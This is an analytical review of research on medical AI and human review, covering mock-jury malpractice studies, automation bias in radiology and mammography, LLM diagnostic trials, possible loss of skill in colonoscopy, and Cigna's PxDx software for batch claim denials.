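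In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction using a case invented by Price and his colleagues. They recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed the answers of 1,356, excluding the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant a lower risk of liability.

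Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 doctors from German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

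| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as AI recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, as AI recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against AI's recommendation | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, against AI's recommendation | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

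(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

In a 2020 study, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when AI had recommended the dose, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points, whether or not AI had recommended it. So a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on AI's advice was rated higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Price and his colleagues had expected the reverse. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants were most lenient in the two scenarios where the doctor followed wrong advice from the AI.

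The US adults in 2023 ranked the four decisions in the same order, but the differences were much smaller. Following AI's recommendation added 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal advantage of following AI would grow as AI became more common, but these results don't support that. They also don't prove that attitudes changed, because the two samples may have differed in other ways and the later study excluded almost half of its US participants.

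Doctors who rejected an AI recommendation for standard care fared worst in every group. When AI recommended the nonstandard dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found in 2023 no significant difference between the ratings of doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it. They describe the two ratings as statistically equivalent, but they had decided in advance to count any difference of less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points here, as equivalent. That margin is larger than the widest gap between any two US averages in the study, which was 0.71, so a doctor who rejects advice to give a nonstandard dose may still face a small penalty.

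### When medical experts decide

In Germany, an expert's opinion often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. An expert may be less impressed by a machine than a juror would be, and more willing to defend a colleague's independent judgment. The researchers asked German doctors to imagine themselves as medical experts in the lawsuit, and these doctors were more lenient than US adults. Their ratings were 0.67 points higher on average across the four scenarios.

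But the doctors also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice 0.72 points lower than one who accepted it, almost exactly the same gap as among US adults. They rated accepting AI's advice as equally reasonable for either dose, whereas laypeople in both countries rated it lower for the nonstandard dose. If anything, the doctors seem to have given AI's advice more weight than the German public did. Jurors' ignorance of medicine does not appear to be the only reason they penalize doctors for overruling AI.

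These doctors were stand-ins for court experts. They worked at four academic hospitals and volunteered because the subject interested them. Few are likely to have had an expert witness's experience of malpractice cases. The comparison is also based on only one chemotherapy decision.

### Missing what AI found

Neither chemotherapy study included a doctor who had no AI, so they cannot show whether AI's agreement protects a doctor or its disagreement harms one. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues added that comparison in a study of radiologists published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

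*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes an experiment that divided 1,334 US adults between two invented lawsuits. A radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one and lung cancer in the other. Participants answered a single question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Those who answered no sided with the patient.

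Some participants read that the radiologist had no AI, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that it had flagged it. Two further groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had found nothing, they learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that actually contain an abnormality, which was 1%. When it had flagged the scan, they learned its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are false alarms, which was 50%. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

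| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share siding with the patient was higher than with no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI, so agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little protection.

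Hindsight may be part of the explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiology malpractice, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality that they can see once someone points it out. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the patient is harmed, which makes the mistake look easier to avoid.

Bernstein suggests another explanation in Garris (2025, *Fault Lines*), which is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The brain bleed case fits this, because participants who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms judged the radiologist about as favorably as participants did when no AI was used. Error rates made less difference in the lung cancer case, and with fewer than 140 people per group, the changes could easily be due to chance.

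Participants may have been reasoning well. If half of the flags are false, dismissing one is not obviously careless. And if an AI that rarely misses anything also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Bernstein's team instead proposed that any reminder of AI's mistakes might make people more forgiving of a radiologist's mistakes. A study could tell these explanations apart by telling participants that only 2% of the flags were false alarms. That should hurt the radiologist's case if participants weigh the evidence, but still help it if they only need a reminder that AI is fallible.

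Even a good AI tool can have a false discovery rate of 50% or more when the condition is rare, though such a rate may make it sound defective. Suppose 10 scans in every 1,000 show a bleed, and the AI flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten real bleeds and about 50 clear scans, so more than 80% of its flags would be false alarms. A jury that hears only that the AI "found the bleed" can't know how many other flags the radiologist had rightly dismissed.

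### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output

The same group then tested whether the verdict would depend on when the radiologist consulted the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage. Some participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. The others were told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times.

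When the radiologist read the image once, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for a radiologist who used no AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants were told before reading the case that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

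The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were identical in both versions, and missing the same bleed twice could even be seen as worse. Participants seem to have been judging how conscientiously the radiologist worked, which is reasonable to consider when deciding whether someone was careless. A radiologist who reads the scan only after seeing the AI's flag may look as though she dismissed it without forming her own opinion. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that does not fit this case well, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding.

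The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether one of them came before the AI's output. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have shown which change mattered. It is also unclear whether double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Double reading is an attractive way for hospitals to reduce legal risk, although it may take more time. Bernstein's team thinks it could also make radiologists more accurate by reducing automation bias, but a study of mock jurors cannot test that. If accuracy does not improve, hospitals would be paying for legal protection for their radiologists that does not make patients safer.

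### From mock jurors to real verdicts

These participants all answered alone, after reading a short description. A real jury hears experts from both sides, may see the scan, and has to reach a verdict together. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy studies, acknowledged in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that expert testimony and how jurors interact also affect liability. An expert for the defense would probably mention the AI's false alarms, which could remove much of the penalty in a case like the brain bleed.

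Discussion could also make the penalty larger. *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of criminal trials, found that the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won. If a court drew juries of twelve at random from people like those in the brain bleed study, about 56% of juries would start with a majority for the patient when there was no AI, and about 92% would when the AI had flagged the bleed. If civil juries behave the same way and the trial itself changes few minds, a 17-point increase in the share of individuals siding with the patient could therefore become a 36-point increase in the share of juries doing so.

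Most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. The experiments still matter for those cases, as Tobia and colleagues note, because lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do. A hospital whose radiologist ignored a correct AI flag may decide to settle rather than go to trial.

The mock jurors also could hold only the doctor responsible. Nobody asked them whether the company that made the AI or the hospital that bought it should pay. Some who sided with the patient may simply have wanted an injured person to get compensation, and finding against the doctor was the only way to provide it.

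### The cost of disagreeing with AI

HeartWise's license shows why it suits a software company to leave the final decision to a doctor. Hospitals and patients want the doctor there too, because they hope her independent judgment will catch the software's errors. To correct those errors she has to overrule the software, and some of her overrides will be mistakes. The experiments suggest that jurors will judge those mistakes more harshly than if she had never had the software.

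Some of that extra blame may be fair. If an AI system is right much more often than a radiologist, she should think hard before rejecting its findings, and a jury can reasonably ask whether she did. But juries see the overrides that went wrong, because nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm. Jurors in a negligence case are supposed to judge whether a decision was reasonable when the doctor made it, which is hard to do without knowing about her correct overrides.

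The safest response for the doctor may be to stop disagreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He argued that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone else pays more for healthcare. Ordering tests mainly to protect against lawsuits is called defensive medicine.

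The mock-jury results suggest that radiologists who practise defensive medicine will follow up everything that either they or the AI finds suspicious. Agreeing with an AI that clears a scan gives a radiologist little legal protection, so she still has reason to follow up her own suspicions, and she takes a legal risk whenever she dismisses a flag. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, following up all of them means sending one patient for unnecessary tests for every patient with a real abnormality. None of the experiments described a patient harmed by such tests, so they didn't measure whether jurors would punish a doctor for being too cautious.

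Radiologists have reason to worry about lawsuits. Their malpractice cases involve diagnostic errors more often than those of other specialties, and payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, nearly double the average for the previous two decades, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Michelle Mello said in Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* that lawyers were strongly warning clients about the liability risks of AI, which could lead hospitals to avoid tools that would help patients.

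The experiments measured how people judge doctors, so they don't show whether fear of lawsuits makes doctors defer to AI. Radiologists do seem to disagree with AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Fear of liability could have contributed, but so could well-founded trust in the tool or a habit of accepting whatever it flagged.

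## Clinicians checking AI output, and the errors they miss

Patients who want a doctor in charge usually expect her to catch the AI's mistakes. Jurors who blame a radiologist for dismissing a correct AI flag likewise assume she could have recognized it as correct. Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on whether clinicians can tell when AI is right or wrong, because many programs already have one human reader check another, and researchers can follow women for years to see who develops cancer.

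### Replacing the second reader

In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a further review, called arbitration, decides. Some centers also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. European guidelines recommend double reading because one reader can overlook a tumor that another would notice, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. But double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs.

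The Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI could do some of this work. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, so AI never cleared a woman on its own. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

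*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the results of two years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

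| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 772 women who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 765 in the other group, so they did not find the extra cancers by recalling many more healthy women.

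Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the follow-up results as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the others may have been slow-growing tumors that would have appeared later, in which case finding them early would be useful, but some might never have caused harm. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors using AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or diagnoses of harmless cancers.

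The MASAI trial is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist when AI chooses which ones do. It is much weaker evidence about what the remaining radiologist contributes, because the trial had no group in which AI worked alone. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, said the results could justify using AI "to ease the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads", which is a more modest aim than replacing them.

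### Overruling AI about breast cancer

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when human readers have to accept or reject an AI's opinion. The study used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centers and replaced the original second reader's opinion with that of an AI system made by Google, which employed some of the researchers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each center's rules would have sent to arbitration. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care, and the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after their mammograms.

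The AI recommended recalling a woman without cancer in 3,124 of the arbitrated cases, and the pairs overruled it in 2,307 (74%). But they also overruled it in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or later received a diagnosis, so they prevented about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer they dismissed.

Most of those 93 cancers were hard to see. The NHS's own readers had found only 13 of them at that screening. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening three years later. AI could have made the most difference for the later-diagnosed cancers, but arbitration removed most of its advantage. The table shows the share of these cancers that at least one reader had flagged before arbitration, and the share that led to a recall after it.

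| | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after | Two humans, before | Two humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that in a companion study at five NHS services, the AI alone flagged 25% of the interval cancers that double reading had missed. Those flags would help patients only if they led to recalls.

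The AI did not give good advice about all 93 women. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined the marked area, saw nothing wrong and dismissed the flag was reasoning sensibly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. In 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas. The other four had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one of them.

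The arbitrators also had little help in judging how seriously to take a mark, because the system drew boxes on the image without showing how suspicious each one was. They could often compare the image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyze. This usually helps, because a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying. But three-quarters of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with AI, so the comparison may sometimes have falsely reassured the arbitrators.

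After arbitration, the human and AI together did about as well as two humans. The human and AI found 49.2% of the cancers diagnosed during the follow-up, compared with 48.0% for two humans, and cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. More cases needed arbitration, but Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by about 40%. So human review made the AI safe to use as a second reader by removing most of its false alarms, but it also removed most of the early diagnoses the AI might have brought.

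### Accepting wrong suggestions

The London arbitrators were skeptical of AI, but other experiments have found radiologists too willing to accept its suggestions. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

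| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but not enough to make radiologists a reliable check. The very experienced ones, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

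The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in real screening. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient would suffer from a wrong answer in the experiment. The comparison is also between good and bad suggestions, rather than bad suggestions and none, so some of the gap must come from correct suggestions raising the scores in the first column.

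A more recent study does include unaided reading. Ten NHS readers examined 60 screening cases with and without AI while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Readers can check an area that AI has marked, but when it marks nothing, they have no particular place to check. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

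AI's false alarms seem to mislead novices more than experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Of the scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but 23% when they could see its flags. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

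Dratsch suggested several remedies in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They included showing how confident the system is in each suggestion and making sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. The second relies on the familiar argument that people take more care when they must answer for the result, but his team did not test it. All the radiologists worked under the same conditions, and none faced a patient afterwards.

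### Wrong advice from language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because they give doctors reasons for a diagnosis instead of a box on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of diagnosis with a language model, involving 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

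The doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. For those who received some flawed recommendations, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the flawed advice probably lowered performance on the other half by more than these averages suggest. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

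The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make doctors reliably notice plausible mistakes. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings help. In it, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the six contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

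The traffic light came from averaging the ratings of three other language models, and these ratings helped the doctors get better at catching one model's mistakes. This could work well in a hospital, but it means the doctor's check is not fully independent of AI. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when the recommendation is wrong, and the doctor may be less suspicious than she would have been without the light.

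Studies that plant errors in AI output also don't show how much of doctors' agreement with a wrong answer comes from deference, because some cases mislead doctors and AI alike. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated deference from shared mistakes by running an AI assistant in the background even when doctors could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

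So perhaps 17 of the 55.8 points came from seeing the suggestion, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The assistant helped overall, with the correct diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, which favored the assistant. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

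Doctors may not defer to machines more than they defer to colleagues. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that is right, a second human opinion can also mislead a doctor, so patients who fear automation bias have reason to worry about some ordinary consultations too.

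### Distrusting AI when it disagrees

AI can improve a doctor's decision only when it disagrees with her and she changes her mind. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to a tool that flags bleeding in the brain. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

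The radiologists may have had good reasons for trusting the tool only when it agreed with them, though a tool trusted only then is of little use. Only 18.5% thought its false alarms were acceptably rare, and only 32.3% agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds. Many complained that it mistook harmless calcium deposits or flaws in the image for blood. One wrote, "Please remove AI completely." A radiologist who has checked dozens of false alarms would be unwise to give the next flag much weight without looking at the scan, and the survey does not show that these radiologists failed to look.

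People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed accepted most of their AI tool's flags, though they were using a different tool for a different condition. Only 6.2% of the teleradiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after AI had labeled it negative, but the NHS readers spent less time looking at cancers that AI had missed. Readers may not notice when AI changes how they look at an image.

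Fear of lawsuits may still lead radiologists to follow up flags they distrust. In the survey, 32.3% said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and one worried that the tool could "frame" them.

### When AI alone outscores doctors using it

On written cases, doctors using AI have often done worse than the AI alone, though they would do better than either alone if they accepted its good advice and rejected the bad. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult cases. The median score was 74% for doctors with ordinary resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

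Goh and colleagues suggested three explanations, which they did not test: the doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The doctors were also using an unfamiliar tool, so training might close the gap.

A later trial suggests that training doctors to use a language model may close part of the gap between their scores and the model's own. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors in Pakistan worked through up to six cases each between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Because both groups had been trained, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from training, and the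 doctors and cases differed from those in the American study.

The remaining 11.5 points may have causes other than doctors rejecting correct answers. Some doctors may not have consulted the model on every case, or may have left out parts of its reasoning that the graders gave marks for. Whatever the reason, doctors using the model gave worse answers than the model did by itself.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer always improves accuracy, but weaker evidence for taking doctors out of clinics, because someone had already written down the relevant facts of each case before the model saw it. In a clinic, a doctor often has to discover those facts by examining the patient or noticing that the patient's story is inconsistent. A doctor can contribute a great deal by gathering the facts and still make the final diagnosis worse by second-guessing a model that has the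 same information.

### Losing skills through routine use

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task herself, and using AI every day might make that harder. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI that points them out in real time helps doctors find more. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they didn't.

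Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to such AI performed without it. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers had performed without AI, before and after the centers introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

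Other explanations are harder to exclude. The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two groups of patients had their colonoscopies at different times. If the centers began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection after the doctors' exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or longer trends could have contributed. The study also ended after three months, so it doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last.

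Even if the effect is real, doctors who expect a machine to point out adenomas may be searching less carefully when it is switched off, rather than losing skill, and they might recover quickly once reminded. Either way, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch what AI misses would have a problem, because they would be least attentive to what AI had failed to mark. Sánchez found no other direct study of skill loss, so the evidence on this important question is thin. Randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without AI, then testing their unaided performance, would give a much better answer.

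### When a reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can detect them, and whether she can act effectively on them.

For AI to help, checking its output has to be much easier than doing the task again. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy, where a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot, than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

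Explanations might make checking easier. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with radiology cases in which a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses from a language model did not significantly improve doctors' accuracy, but an answer with step-by-step reasoning improved it by about 12 percentage points. A persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, however, and according to both reviews, explanations do not reliably protect against automation bias. The useful explanations are probably those that a doctor can compare with something she can see, such as a test result or an area on a scan.

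A reviewer is also more useful when she knows something the AI doesn't, or has reached her own opinion before seeing its output. The first human reader in the London study had judged each mammogram without AI, so the AI's failure to flag a tumor could not have drawn that reader's attention away from it. The NHS readers in the eye-tracking study did not have that protection. But reading first without AI takes more time, and hospitals want the technology in large part to save radiologists' time.

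Finally, the radiologist has to know how often the AI is right in cases like the one in front of her. The London arbitrators saw boxes without scores, and most of those who completed a survey afterwards said they only "somewhat trusted" the system. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers which of the AI's flags later turned out to be cancer. In breast screening, that feedback can take three years, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag usually won't find out unless her hospital keeps track and tells her.

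## Insurance doctors signing denials produced by software

The clinicians in those studies looked at the case before agreeing or disagreeing with the software. But doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims for tests and treatments without opening the patient's file, according to a March 2023 investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but software had already picked out the claims to reject.

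### How Cigna's software chose claims to deny

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a clinic bills Cigna, it gives one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes in a batch to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can deny the whole batch with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

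PxDx is a rule-based tool that looks up codes on a list written by people, whereas the AI models that diagnose patients learned from data. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It is fair to say that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, but a fixed series of steps that turns codes into a decision is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

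A list that is right about most patients can still be wrong about one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in 2021 a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor seems to have consulted the records and still made a poor decision, so requiring doctors to read the records would not guarantee good reviews.

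PxDx also changed which claims were worth denying. Normally a nurse and then a doctor would review a claim before Cigna denied it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it did so after estimating that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

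Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that the list caught unneeded or even harmful care that Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about many of the claims. But if the list is good enough to use without a doctor's review, the doctor's signature adds little except the impression that a doctor has considered the patient's case.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

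According to internal Cigna records reported by ProPublica, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending two minutes on each would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarized their cases, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna also said, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. At 1.2 seconds per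 claim, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

Cigna's other replies are mostly about how much harm PxDx could do. The company says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. The review happens after treatment, so it cannot stop a patient from receiving care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for what Cigna refuses to pay. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. But no doctor needs to review those claims, so the figure doesn't measure how well doctors review the others. A more useful figure would be how often a doctor paid a claim that the software had marked for denial.

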